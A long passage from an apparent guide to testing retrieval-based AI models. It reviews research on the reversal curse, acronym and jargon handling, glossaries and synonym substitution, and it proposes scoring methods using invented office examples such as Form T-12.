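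Masked diffusion models, which write by filling in masked positions in any order, show the reversal curse much less. The usual explanation is that they learn from the words on both sides of a gap, as GLM does. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, find this explanation incomplete. Masking the form in the training sentence leaves "… goes to the Finance Office", which teaches the model to recover the form from an office on its right. A reversed question puts the office on the left, as in "The Finance Office receives …", an arrangement the model was not trained on.

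Their analysis splits the support that one token gives to an answer into two factors:

> support for A from B = α × Y(A, B)

Y is the stored evidence that B points to A. The attention weight α determines how strongly the model uses that evidence from a given position. In most current models, word position affects α but not Y, so the evidence the model learned with the office on the right remains stored when the office moves to the left.

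To test this, the researchers trained one-layer models on strings that contained one pair of letters, always in the same order. The diffusion model scored 34 to 56 per cent on the opposite order, depending on the length of the string, and an autoregressive model scored 0. In strings of ten tokens, changes to how the diffusion model represented position lowered its reverse score from 43 per cent to 12 or raised it to almost 100, as the analysis predicts. In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, the probability of the correct name in reversed questions rose steadily during one-way training but stayed below the forward probability. The proofs cover only the one-layer case. They don't explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child", or when it might reverse a relation that it should leave alone.

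A model that answers in both directions may still store the fact separately for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two kinds of training that reduce the reversal curse. One used a model that reads in both directions and fills in gaps. The other gave an ordinary forward-reading model each statement first with a gap and then in full. In the last column, the researchers never required the model to predict the item named first in the statement.

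| Facts | Two-way reader | Forward reader with gaps | First item never predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The zeros show that a model has to practise producing the first-named item before it can give that item as an answer. The researchers then compared the models' internal states. The states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not tell whether a step from one fact led to its reverse or to certain other facts. They conclude that the models store each direction as a separate entry, though they note that their classifier could detect only linear patterns.

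The two groups use "reverse" differently, which may be why this seems to conflict with Jeon and colleagues' shared evidence. Jeon and colleagues always predict A from B and change the word order. Coda-Forno and colleagues compare predicting B from A with predicting A from B. A model could well keep a separate entry for each prediction and use either entry in any word order.

### Multiple choice and reasoning models

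*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports results for 13 more recent models on real facts. All except Gemini-2.5-Flash recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, recalled 82.9 per cent with direct questions and less with reverse ones. The gap disappeared in multiple choice, where reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. The researchers infer that the models know the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it.

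Another reading of the multiple-choice result is that a list of options lets a model work forwards from each one. Given "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" and four actors, it can recall each actor's mother. An experiment by Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, supports this reading. They trained six chat models on the invented celebrities and asked each model for the name that matched a description.

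| Order in training | Open question | Choice of four names |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

Guessing would give 25 per cent in the last column. Models that had learned the description first could write the correct name unaided but then fail to pick it from a list of four. When the researchers told some of the models to write down the relevant fact before choosing, most of the facts began with a name. The models apparently start from the names in the list and recall what follows each one, which works only if the name came first in training. If they had learned the link in both directions, the bottom right-hand score should have been well above chance.

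Reasoning also helps, perhaps for the same reason. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, letting models think before they answered narrowed the gap between direct and reverse questions. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained a model to reason about facts it had learned, then tested it on the invented celebrities. The model proposed candidate names and checked each against what it had learned, which is roughly the search that Bayes' rule calls for. This improved results on strict reversals somewhat, but putting the facts in the prompt worked better, and the paper describes reversal from memory as a persistent challenge even for models that reason.

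The question format and the reasoning setting can therefore determine whether the reversal curse appears at all. A test of recall should use open questions and record the reasoning setting. These results do not show how large a gap remains in GPT-5's several successors.

### O'Brien's explanation

O'Brien attributes the reversal curse to embeddings that a model builds by reading forward. This is partly right, because each token's internal representation in an autoregressive model can draw only on the tokens before it. When the model reads "Form T-12 goes to the Finance Office", its representation of "Form T-12" contains nothing about the office.

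The failure to reverse relations comes more from what training required the model to predict than from the order in which it processed text. Coda-Forno and colleagues' model reached 45 per cent on the invented celebrities once it was trained to fill gaps, and Ma and colleagues got their model to about 50 per cent by changing only the training sentences. Both models processed text from left to right throughout, so forward reading does not cause the failure by itself.

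The word "embedding" can also mislead someone testing a RAG assistant. The search stage uses embeddings too, but only to find passages, and a fault there is separate from the reversal curse. A tester who takes the explanation literally might look in the document database for a weakness that comes from the model's training.

### When the rule is in the prompt

When a RAG assistant has found the right passage, it answers from the retrieved text, so a reversal pair tests reading rather than recall. Berglund and colleagues also tested this by putting a statement about an invented celebrity in the prompt, along with three worked examples, and asking for the same fact in the other direction. GPT-3 models of four sizes scored between 97 and 100 per cent, including models that scored about zero when they had to rely on training.

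However, that test was easy because each statement contained one name and one description, and the question repeated one of the two. A model could answer correctly by copying the other, without understanding the relation.

Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, made copying riskier by using two names. After "The son of Michael is John", the model had to continue "The father of John is". The researchers compared the probabilities of the two names:

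> margin = log p(correct name) − log p(other name)

A negative margin means that the model gives "The father of John is John" a higher probability than the correct sentence. GPT-2, a model from 2019, did this even when trained on large amounts of web text. The researchers suggest that it copies the name from the same position in the first sentence, much as Ma and colleagues' model answered that Bob's wife was Bob. With more training data, the margin of their own experimental model improved from about −2.5 to −1.1, but the correct name was still only about a third as probable as the wrong one. Mistral 7B, a larger and newer model, largely solved the problem.

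A current assistant is therefore unlikely to fail on simple reversals within a prompt. But *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* lists converse relations, such as "parent of" and "child of", among the kinds of logic in which studies have found weaknesses, so testers should still include them. If a RAG system scores low on reversed questions, there are more likely causes than the reversal curse. The search may have missed the passage, the reversed question may have several answers spread across different documents, or the assistant may have ignored the passage and answered from memory.

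The tester can narrow this down by pasting the rule into the prompt and asking both questions again. If the reversed question now succeeds, the fault probably lies in what the search supplied. If it still fails, the model has trouble reading the rule. Asking both questions without any documents also helps. If the rule is invented, the assistant should say in both directions that it does not know.

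Recall matters again if an organisation fine-tunes a model on its own manuals and lets it answer without a search. Manuals often state rules in only one order, such as "submit Form X to Office Y". The reversal curse predicts that such a model could answer a traveller who asks where a form goes, but fail to answer an office that asks which forms to expect.

### Checking that the reversal is valid

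An inverse relation always holds for the same pairs as the original, but it is easy to write a different relation by mistake. Only the first rule below comes from the T-12 example. The others are more invented examples.

| Rule | Valid reversal | Invalid reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Form T-12 goes to the Finance Office. | The Finance Office receives Form T-12. | The Finance Office submits Form T-12. |
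| Form T-12 is a travel form. | One of the travel forms is Form T-12. | Any travel form is Form T-12. |
| Every traveller must submit Form T-12. | Form T-12 is compulsory for every traveller. | Everyone who submits Form T-12 is a traveller. |
| If a form is late, the office rejects it. | If the office has not rejected a form, it was not late. | If the office has rejected a form, it was late. |

Whether a sentence of the form "A is B" can be reversed depends on what "is" means. In "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'", it means that the two are the same person, so the sentence can be reversed. In "Form T-12 is a travel form", it means that the form belongs to a group, so the reversal is invalid. Invalid reversals make useful control items because an assistant that agrees with them is reversing too freely.

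### Listing all the correct answers

"To which office is Form T-12 submitted?" has one answer, but the reversed question, "Which forms go to the Finance Office?", has as many answers as the documents contain. If the Finance Office receives Form E-4 for expenses and Form A-7 for cash advances as well as Form T-12, the answer key is {T-12, E-4, A-7}. The tester has to search every document to compile it, because the sentence about T-12 does not mention the other two forms.

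A reply to a question of this kind can be incomplete, or it can contain forms that do not belong. Two measures keep these faults apart:

> Completeness = correct forms listed / all correct forms
>
> Precision = correct forms listed / all forms listed

The reply "T-12 and A-7" has a completeness of 2/3 and a precision of 1. If the assistant adds Form T-21, which goes to Human Resources, precision falls to 2/3. A tester who checks only for T-12 would give both replies full credit.

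Comparing a complete list with a single office name is unfair to the reversed direction, since finding three facts is harder than finding one. The tester can avoid this in three ways:

- Ask for any one member of the set ("Name a form that goes to the Finance Office") and accept all three.
- Add the same detail to both questions, so that each has one answer: "To which office must travellers submit Form T-12 within 5 working days of return?" and "Which form must travellers submit to the Finance Office within 5 working days of return?"
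- Choose a relation that pairs items one to one, such as a form's number and its title.

The second method works only if no other form has the same deadline. The detail appears in both questions, so the pair still differs in only one factor.

Berglund and colleagues asked for any child of a parent but counted only one particular child as correct, so they allowed ten tries in case the model named a sibling first. Allowing ten tries can inflate a score considerably. A model with a 4 per cent chance of success on each independent try would get credit for about a third of the questions (1 − 0.96¹⁰). Accepting any of the parent's children on a single try is simpler and stricter.

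### Matching difficulty and answer length

Long answers are harder to reproduce exactly than short ones. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on questions that followed the training order was 96.7 per cent when the answer was a name and 50.0 per cent when it was a description. The researchers attribute part of the difference to exact-match scoring. After fill-in training, GLM was also better at producing short names than long descriptions. "The Finance Office" and "Form T-12" are both short, so they make a reasonable pair. If one answer has to be longer, the scorer should check for the fact rather than the exact words.

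The two answers may also differ in how easy they are to guess. General expectations may lead an assistant to the Finance Office, but not to "T-12". The run without documents measures this. With g as the score in that run and p as the score with the rule available, a rough correction is

> Corrected score = (p − g) / (1 − g)

For example, an assistant might name the right office in 40 per cent of runs without the rule and 95 per cent with it, and the right form in 0 per cent without the rule and 90 per cent with it. The corrected scores would be 92 per cent for the office and 90 per cent for the form, so guessing would account for most of the five-point gap in the scores with the rule. The formula assumes that an assistant that fails to use the rule guesses correctly as often as it does without the rule.

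A tester who can edit a copy of the documents can make a better comparison by writing one version of the rule in each order and asking both questions about each version. This gives four scores, as in Berglund and colleagues' design. The figures here are invented.

| Sentence in the documents | Question asks for the office | Question asks for the form |
|---|---|---|
| "Travellers must submit Form T-12 to the Finance Office." | 96% | 88% |
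| "The Finance Office receives Form T-12 from travellers." | 94% | 90% |

Direction accounts for about two points. The average is 93 per cent (96 and 90) when the question starts from the item that the sentence names first, and 91 per cent (94 and 88) when it starts from the other item. The question about the form is harder with either wording of the document, by an average of six points. A tester who used only the first sentence would see a gap of eight points and might attribute it to the reversal.

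### Scoring the set

Since the correct answers of a reversal pair differ, each question needs its own key. For the T-12 rule, with E-4 and A-7 also going to the Finance Office, a full set looks like this:

| Item | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | To which office is Form T-12 submitted? | The Finance Office |
| Repeat run | To which office is Form T-12 submitted? | The Finance Office |
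| Reversed, any answer | Name a form that goes to the Finance Office. | T-12, E-4 or A-7 |
| Reversed, full list | Which forms go to the Finance Office? | T-12, E-4 and A-7 |
| Role-swap control | Does the Finance Office submit Form T-12 to travellers? | No |

The seed and the "any answer" item form the reversal pair. The full list gets its own score because it measures completeness as well as direction.

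As with typo pairs, the tester should report separately the number of pairs in which the assistant succeeds only on the seed and the number in which it succeeds only in reverse. Counts of 12 and 10 in 100 pairs suggest that the two directions are about equally hard, while counts of 20 and 2 suggest that the assistant is much weaker in reverse.

Screening on the seed question alone biases these counts, because it removes pairs in which the model would answer only the reversed question correctly. The tester should either skip the screening or apply it to both questions and then do a fresh run, as for typo pairs.

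## Acronyms and specialist terms

An employee who meets an unfamiliar acronym can see that it stands for something and ask what. A familiar word with a niche local definition gives no such sign, so the two kinds of jargon need different test items.

The examples use two additions to the invented office. Staff use "TR" for both Form T-12, titled "Travel Report", and the "training record" that employees send to Human Resources after a course. The office handbook defines a working day as any day from Monday to Thursday, because the Finance Office closes on Fridays.

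### Three pairs and their right responses

| Version | Question | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Full term | To which office does an employee submit a travel report? | Answer: the Finance Office |
| Acronym, no clue | To which office does an employee submit a TR? | Question: a travel report or a training record? |
| Acronym, clue to travel | To which office does an employee submit a TR after a trip? | Expansion, then answer: a travel report goes to the Finance Office |
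| Acronym, clue to training | To which office does an employee submit a TR after a course? | Expansion, then answer: a training record goes to Human Resources |
| Niche term, definition supplied | A traveller returns on a Monday. What is the last day for submitting Form T-12? | Answer: Tuesday of the following week |
| Niche term, definition withheld | The same question | Answer with its assumption: Monday of the following week, if Fridays count |

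The first pair compares the full term with the acronym alone. If the organisation uses the acronym for two different terms, the assistant should ask which one the employee means. If it stands for only one, as "FO" might for Finance Office, the assistant should spell it out and answer, so that the employee can notice a wrong guess.

The second pair consists of the acronym alone and the acronym with a clue to its field. The tester should compare "a TR after a trip" with "a TR", not with "a travel report", because the full term changes two things at once: it replaces the acronym and removes the clue. The clue should point to the field without naming the office. "A TR after a course" is the control item, since an assistant that always reads "TR" as "travel report" will get it wrong.

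In the third pair, the wording stays the same, but the tester supplies the definition in one version and withholds it in the other. Counting starts on Tuesday, so the fifth working day is normally the following Monday. If Friday doesn't count as a working day, it is the following Tuesday, so the tester can tell from the answer which meaning the assistant used. To withhold the definition, the tester has to remove it from both the prompt and the document collection.

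Some replies fall between these categories. "Travel reports go to the Finance Office and training records to Human Resources" answers the bare "TR" question without asking which meaning was intended, and most employees would find it helpful. The tester should decide beforehand whether to accept it. O'Brien counts an appropriate "I don't know" as a successful response, so the scoring form should also include that option.

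### Unknown term or wrong sense

An assistant that sends a travel report to Human Resources may never have encountered "TR" as "travel report", or it may know both meanings and have picked the wrong one. Supplying the definition would correct either error, so it can't show which one occurred. Testing the assistant with and without a clue can distinguish them, because a clue helps it choose between meanings it already knows but doesn't teach it a new one.

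| Acronym with a clue | Acronym with its definition | Likely cause of an error on the bare acronym |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | It knew the term but chose the wrong sense |
| Wrong | Right | It did not know the term |
| Wrong | Wrong | It could not apply the definition, or ignored it |

The clue can sometimes help too much. An assistant could guess "trip report" from "trip" and the letters T and R, and reach the right office without knowing the term. It could also know both expansions but overlook the clue. Asking "What can TR stand for in this office?" in a separate session helps settle doubtful cases.

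Recognising an acronym is much easier for a language model than expanding it. *ACE-ICD* (2025), a study of acronym expansion for assigning diagnosis codes, compared models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The smallest found 84.5 per cent of the acronyms and the largest 90.5 per cent, but the share they expanded correctly rose from 18.8 to 60.8 per cent. Even a small model can therefore usually recognise an acronym it cannot expand, and so could ask what it means.

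A model may notice that it doesn't know a term and still not ask what it means. *X-SYNTH* (2026), which describes a system that learns a company's vocabulary from its employees' activity, gives an example in which a salesman receives an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO". Claude Opus 4.6 noted in its reasoning that it knew neither abbreviation, but concluded that there was no new business opportunity to file. "FZ" meant "Formal Zone", the company's term for filing one. This is a single case that the developers of a rival system chose, but it shows why the scorer should judge the final reply, since someone who saw only that reply would not know that the model had failed to understand the request.

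Other tests supply the possible expansions, so they measure only the choice between senses. GLADIS, a large collection of acronyms in context, has an average of 200 candidates for each one. *LELA* (2026), which links names and acronyms to their meanings, gives results for three fields:

| Method | General | Scientific | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most common expansion | 53.2% | 12.3% | 54.0% |
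| LELA with the model Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.1% | 45.5% | 61.5% |

Always choosing the most common expansion gets more than half of the general and biomedical items right, even though it ignores the context. The same strategy would score well on an office test in which "TR" nearly always meant "travel report", so the tester should use both clues equally often.

### The railway acronym study

SNCF, the French national railway, supplied the texts for a 2025 competition on acronyms. Each item contained a short technical passage, one acronym and 2 to 13 candidate expansions. "EP", for example, had 11 candidates, including the French for "public inquiry", "practical exercise" and "private siding". For 68 of the 492 training items, no candidate was correct and the system was supposed to select none.

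Hribach, Mechhour and colleagues (2025), in *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation*, describe the winning entry. Their system handled each of the 519 test items in four steps:

1. It looked up the acronym in a glossary built from public railway glossaries, SNCF documents and the training items, and put the listed expansions into the prompt.
2. If the acronym had appeared in training, it added up to six worked examples.
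3. If the acronym was new and its candidates resembled one another, it switched to a stricter prompt with explicit rules for choosing.
4. It combined the answers of several models by vote.

The competition scored entries by F1, which combines precision (P) with completeness, which researchers usually call recall (R):

> F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Set-up | F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard prompt only | 0.857 |
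| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, strict prompt only | 0.837 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, switching between prompts | 0.894 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, switching between prompts | 0.885 |
| Full system with voting | 0.907 |

An F1 of 0.907 does not mean that the system resolved 90.7 per cent of the acronyms. It also doesn't show how often the system correctly selected nothing, and Hribach and colleagues don't report that score separately. An office tester would want it, since answering "none of these fits" was the closest a system in the competition could come to asking the user a question.

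Switching between prompts improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by nearly four points over the standard prompt. The researchers also credit the glossary, but both of their sample prompts contain glossary entries, so the comparison does not isolate the glossary's contribution. One of the worked examples in their sample prompt contains the words "EP embranchement particulier", yet the answer key marks that expansion, and every other, as wrong. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be mistakes in the key.

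### A general model against a medical one

If an assistant struggles with a field's vocabulary, an obvious remedy is a model trained on that field. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested this with two versions of Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters. One was the general instruction-tuned model, and the other, UltraMedical, had further training on medical text. Both had two tasks based on hospital notes:

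- In the first, the model saw a term in a note and chose its definition from five. The wrong options were definitions of similar things, such as other blood vessels when the term was "aorta".
- In the second, the model decided whether a term in a note was medical jargon that a layperson would probably not understand.

| Task | Items | Guessing | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
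| Choose the definition | 1,495 | 20% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Recognise jargon | 2,990 | 50% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The two-point difference on definitions could be due to chance, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. The larger difference on recognising jargon is statistically significant. The general model was right on 368 items that the medical model got wrong, while the reverse happened on 197.

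The two models made opposite errors. In 367 of those 368 cases, the medical model had called an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", jargon. In 196 of the 197 cases where only the general model was wrong, it had missed jargon, such as "dressings" on a surgical wound or "compression" therapy for swollen legs. The medical model was also more confident than its accuracy justified.

The answer key weakens the evidence that the medical model was wrong. Keng and Sun took all the terms from a list that experts had marked as hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education, then reclassified a term as ordinary if its medical definition resembled a non-medical one in Wiktionary, an online dictionary. Even the "ordinary" terms were therefore ones that an expert had considered difficult, and the task asked whether a layperson would understand them. In some of the 367 cases, the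 medical model may have agreed with the experts.

Keng and Sun also tested only one pair of small models, and they note that UltraMedical's particular training may explain the result. The study doesn't show that specialist models are worse in general, but it gives a buyer reason to run the same jargon items on a specialist model and a general one before assuming the specialist is better.

Training on the whole field would in any case do little to help a model with "TR", because the organisation invented it. In a small, early test of chatbots, *Observations on LLMs for Telecom Domain* (Soman and Ranjani, 2023) found a similar divide between an industry's vocabulary and one company's products. Five experts rated answers to four questions about mobile networks, and GPT-4 averaged 4.6 out of 5. But GPT-4 and the three other chatbots all gave wrong figures when asked for the operating conditions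 of one company's router.

### MMLU-SR and NewTerm

Two benchmarks from 2024 tested whether models could handle words with unfamiliar meanings. In *MMLU-SR*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) replaced important terms in MMLU questions with arbitrary words and defined each one. One item defines "Hat" as a laboratory technique for measuring enzyme activity, then asks which disease's carriers Hat can identify. The researchers replaced terms in the question, in the answer options, or in both.

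| Model | Original | Question changed | Options changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 79.2% | 75.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 76.5% | 71.2% | 60.2% | 57.6% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to poor comprehension and reliance on memorised terms. However, some of their definitions leave out information needed to answer the question. The answer to the "Hat" question is Tay-Sachs disease, because it involves a missing enzyme. In the changed options, Tay-Sachs is called "Dummy" and defined as a rare genetic disorder that causes progressive destruction, with no mention of an enzyme. GPT-4 took it for Huntington's disease, another progressive genetic disorder. A model had to guess the hidden term because the definition was not enough to identify the correct answer.

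In one set of moral questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 81.3 to 14.3 per cent when the researchers changed the answer options. This is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so a fault in the items or a systematic misreading is more likely than ordinary confusion.

*NewTerm* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) uses real terms that dictionaries had recently added. It includes 300 terms for each of two years, divided equally among new words, new phrases and old words with new meanings. For example, the phrase "tall relative" can mean an influential patron. Each model answered questions about the terms twice, once with the term's definition in the prompt and once without it.

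Adding the definition raised the average accuracy of 15 models on the 2022 terms from 57.7 to 87.1 per cent, so most of the original errors came from the terms and not from the difficulty of the task. The comparison does not show whether a model had never seen the new meaning or had defaulted to the old one. Deng and colleagues examined 135 of ChatGPT's errors and found that it sometimes ignored the new term and sometimes took it literally, for example by reading "tall relative" as a tall family member. They also found that models with more recent training data had learned only some of the new terms.

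### Current models and missing definitions

Some current models rarely fail to follow a definition in the prompt. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested three models on 1,244 items in which the prompt assigns a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, followed the new meaning in 99.8 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0 per cent, so testers still have to check this for each model. The items, which people wrote for an earlier project, differ from the MMLU-SR questions, so comparing scores on the two tests does not measure progress.

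Wu and Xiao focused more on missing definitions. They invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then wrote multiple-choice questions about three kinds of term. The table gives error rates without the definitions.

| Kind of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word, usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary word, local meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |

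An invented word has no familiar meaning to confuse with the right one, so the difference between the first two rows roughly estimates the harm from not knowing a term, which is 8.5 points for GPT-6 Astra. The further rise of 23.8 points in the last row suggests that a familiar but wrong meaning does more harm than simply not knowing the term. The estimate is rough because each row uses different questions.

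The same thing happened with real contracts. In one agreement, a definition limits "Trademarks" to the names in an exhibit, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor must report use of a similar name that is not in the exhibit, GPT-5.6 Terra answered incorrectly when given only the reporting clause and correctly when also given the definition.

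Asking the model again often fails to expose such an error. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 synthetic questions wrong, and on 93 of those 229 it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further runs. Its stated confidence was no useful warning either. For ordinary words with local meanings, a wrong answer had lower confidence than a right one only about 46 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. A second model may not help, since DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78 per cent of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with about 29 per cent if their errors had been unrelated.

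An assistant can give the same wrong answer to a seed item and its repeat run, and so look reliable. A tester can detect this by comparing the assistant's answers with and without the term's definition, provided the tester has taken the correct answer from the full set of documents.

### Glossaries as a remedy

A glossary can help by supplying the missing definitions. On Wu and Xiao's synthetic questions, the original definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 69.9 to 96.6 per cent, and a short explanation that another model had drafted from the source raised it to 94.9 per cent. When DeepSeek wrote its own explanation without the source, accuracy reached only 70.8 per cent, because the explanation corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. The organisation therefore has to provide the content, though a model can help draft it.

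In the contract tests, definitions corrected only about half of the errors. Some contract questions may depend on facts outside the definition, and some answers in the key may be wrong. Two models checked a sample of 20 contract questions, and both supported the key on only 13.

A complete glossary is also hard to build and use. *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* (2025), which describes an assistant for power-station staff, gives three reasons: nobody can list every term, some acronyms have several meanings, and too many definitions in the prompt can distract the model. The staff's terms include "WR" for "work request" and "megger the motor", which means to test the motor's insulation with a particular brand of instrument.

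One way to shorten the prompt is to include only the glossary entries relevant to the question. In *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of industrial assistants, a model first receives the question and a list of glossary terms and picks out the acronyms in the question. A second prompt then includes only the entries for those acronyms. This suits acronyms, which are easy to spot, but a similar step could easily skip "working day" because it looks like ordinary English. A misspelled acronym might also be missed. Soman and Ranjani's test questions included "let" for "LTE", a mobile-network standard, and an exact-match search would not find it.

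An entry for an ambiguous acronym should list every expansion and say what to do when the context does not settle the matter:

> TR: (1) travel report; (2) training record. If the question does not show which one is meant, ask.

The entry leaves out the two offices on purpose. If it named them, the assistant could answer from the glossary, and the test would no longer show whether the assistant had found and applied the rule.

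The tester can measure the glossary's effect by running all the questions with and without it. The set should include a case where the local definition does not apply, because an assistant might apply it too broadly, much as UltraMedical tended to identify ordinary words as jargon. One such question is "On Monday, a travel agency promises a refund within 5 working days. What is the last day for the refund?" If the agency works from Monday to Friday, the answer is the following Monday, and an assistant that answers "Tuesday" has wrongly applied the Finance Office's calendar.

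## Synonyms and contextual synonyms

A dictionary synonym means the same as another word to speakers of the language in general. "Hand in" can replace "submit" in a question about Form T-12, and an assistant can understand it without knowing anything about the office. A contextual synonym works only in one setting. Colleagues who write "the travel reg" may know exactly which document they mean, but an outsider can't look it up in a dictionary.

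Two questions that differ only by a dictionary synonym should always produce the same answer. With a contextual synonym, the expected relation between the answers depends on how much of the setting the question includes.

### Why automatic replacement changes the meaning

Most words have several senses, and a synonym usually matches only one of them. "Submit" can mean "hand in" or "give in". A program that replaces "submit" with a synonym without checking the sense could produce "To which office must travellers yield Form T-12?"

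Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined a program that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, until a news classifier makes a mistake. The program replaced 26,600 words across 4,140 altered texts. Only 20.2 per cent of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4 per cent matched a different sense. In a film review that reads "I highly recommend it", for example, WordNet lists "commend" for the right sense of "recommend" and "urge" for another.

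The program kept swapping words until the classifier failed, so random replacement may have a different error rate. Chiang and Lee also used an automatic tool to identify each word's sense, and it makes mistakes too. But the fault is in the method, which researchers still use. For example, *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) replaces random words with WordNet synonyms and assumes that this largely preserves the meaning.

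Choosing replacements by the similarity of their embeddings does not ensure that they are synonyms, because related words also have similar embeddings. When Chiang and Lee took the 30 nearest neighbours of each word, on average fewer than one was a synonym in the right sense. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) used a specialised medical tool and chose the closest candidate, but one of its examples replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it.

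### Checking a synonym in its sentence

A tester has to judge a replacement both in the sentence where it will appear and against the documents the assistant uses. The table applies this to the T-12 rule.

| Original | Replacement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| submit | hand in | Valid |
| submit | yield | Invalid, because it belongs to another sense of "submit" |
| travellers | employees | Too wide, because some employees have not travelled |
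| working days | business days | Unsafe, because the handbook gives "working day" a special meaning |
| Form T-12 | the Travel Report | Valid, but the title adds a clue that the form concerns travel |

"Business day" is a dictionary synonym for "working day", but it fails here because the office's working week ends on Thursday. An employee who reads "business days" would probably count Friday.

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, check meaning by implication instead of similarity. They note that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can receive a high similarity score despite being opposites. Their test accepts a new version p′ of a statement p only if each implies the other:

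> p ⇒ p′ and p′ ⇒ p

A model trained to recognise implication applies the test first. A second model then reviews the surviving versions, and a clinician audits the result.

An office tester can check a contextual synonym by turning the question and its answer into a statement, substituting the new wording, and checking that each version implies the other. Suppose the statement is "Employees who travel must submit Form T-12 to the Finance Office." Replacing "employees who travel" with "employees" fails the test, because a rule for all employees covers those who travel, but a rule for those who travel doesn't cover all employees. Replacing "submit" with "hand in" passes, because each version implies the other.

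*Brittlebench* uses a looser standard, under which a change preserves the meaning if the expected answer stays the same. "To which office must employees submit Form T-12?" would pass, because the answer is still the Finance Office. But an assistant might reasonably reply that only employees who have travelled need the form, and a scorer could mistake this correction for a failure, a problem that the two-way test avoids.

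### Word replacement and sentence restructuring in 23 models

Many studies reword whole questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), for instance, used a model to write five paraphrases of each benchmark question. A paraphrase can change both the words and the structure, so a lower score does not show which change caused it.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, separated the two. They tested 23 models, from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on three benchmarks:

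- MMLU has 15,858 multiple-choice questions on many subjects.
- SQuAD asks the model to find an answer in a Wikipedia passage. The researchers used a sample of 1,000 questions.
- AMEGA has 135 open questions about 20 clinical cases. A model marks each answer against medical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case.

The researchers told Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) to replace words with synonyms throughout each item while keeping the meaning and any specialist terms. To restructure sentences, a program analysed the grammar of each one and selected a suitable change, such as active to passive, which Llama then made. Every model answered the original and both changed versions.

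Kostić and colleagues compared the rankings of the models with Kendall's τ:

> τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the order did not change. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.93 means about nine pairs changed order.

| Benchmark and measure | Average drop, words replaced | Average drop, sentences restructured | τ, words replaced | τ, sentences restructured |
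|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in per cent | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the correct answer (F1) in per cent | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Word replacement significantly lowered MMLU accuracy for 22 of the 23 models. GPT-5-mini's accuracy, for example, fell from 80.0 to 70.7 per cent. The evidence from SQuAD and AMEGA is weaker. On SQuAD, the two kinds of change lowered scores by similar amounts, and on AMEGA, word replacement significantly lowered the score for only nine models. AMEGA scores also depend on a model grader, and *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) found that such graders can miss clinical synonyms.

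The researchers call leaderboards brittle, but the rankings changed least on MMLU, where the scores fell most. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-Nano dropped from 8th to 12th place after word replacement. The models in 8th to 12th place began within 0.4 points of one another on SQuAD's measure of how similar an answer is to the correct one, so small differences in how much each model lost were enough to reorder them.

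The drop in scores after word replacement is not consistently linked to model size. Larger models lost more points on MMLU (correlation of 0.84) but fewer on SQuAD and AMEGA (correlations of −0.47 and −0.67).

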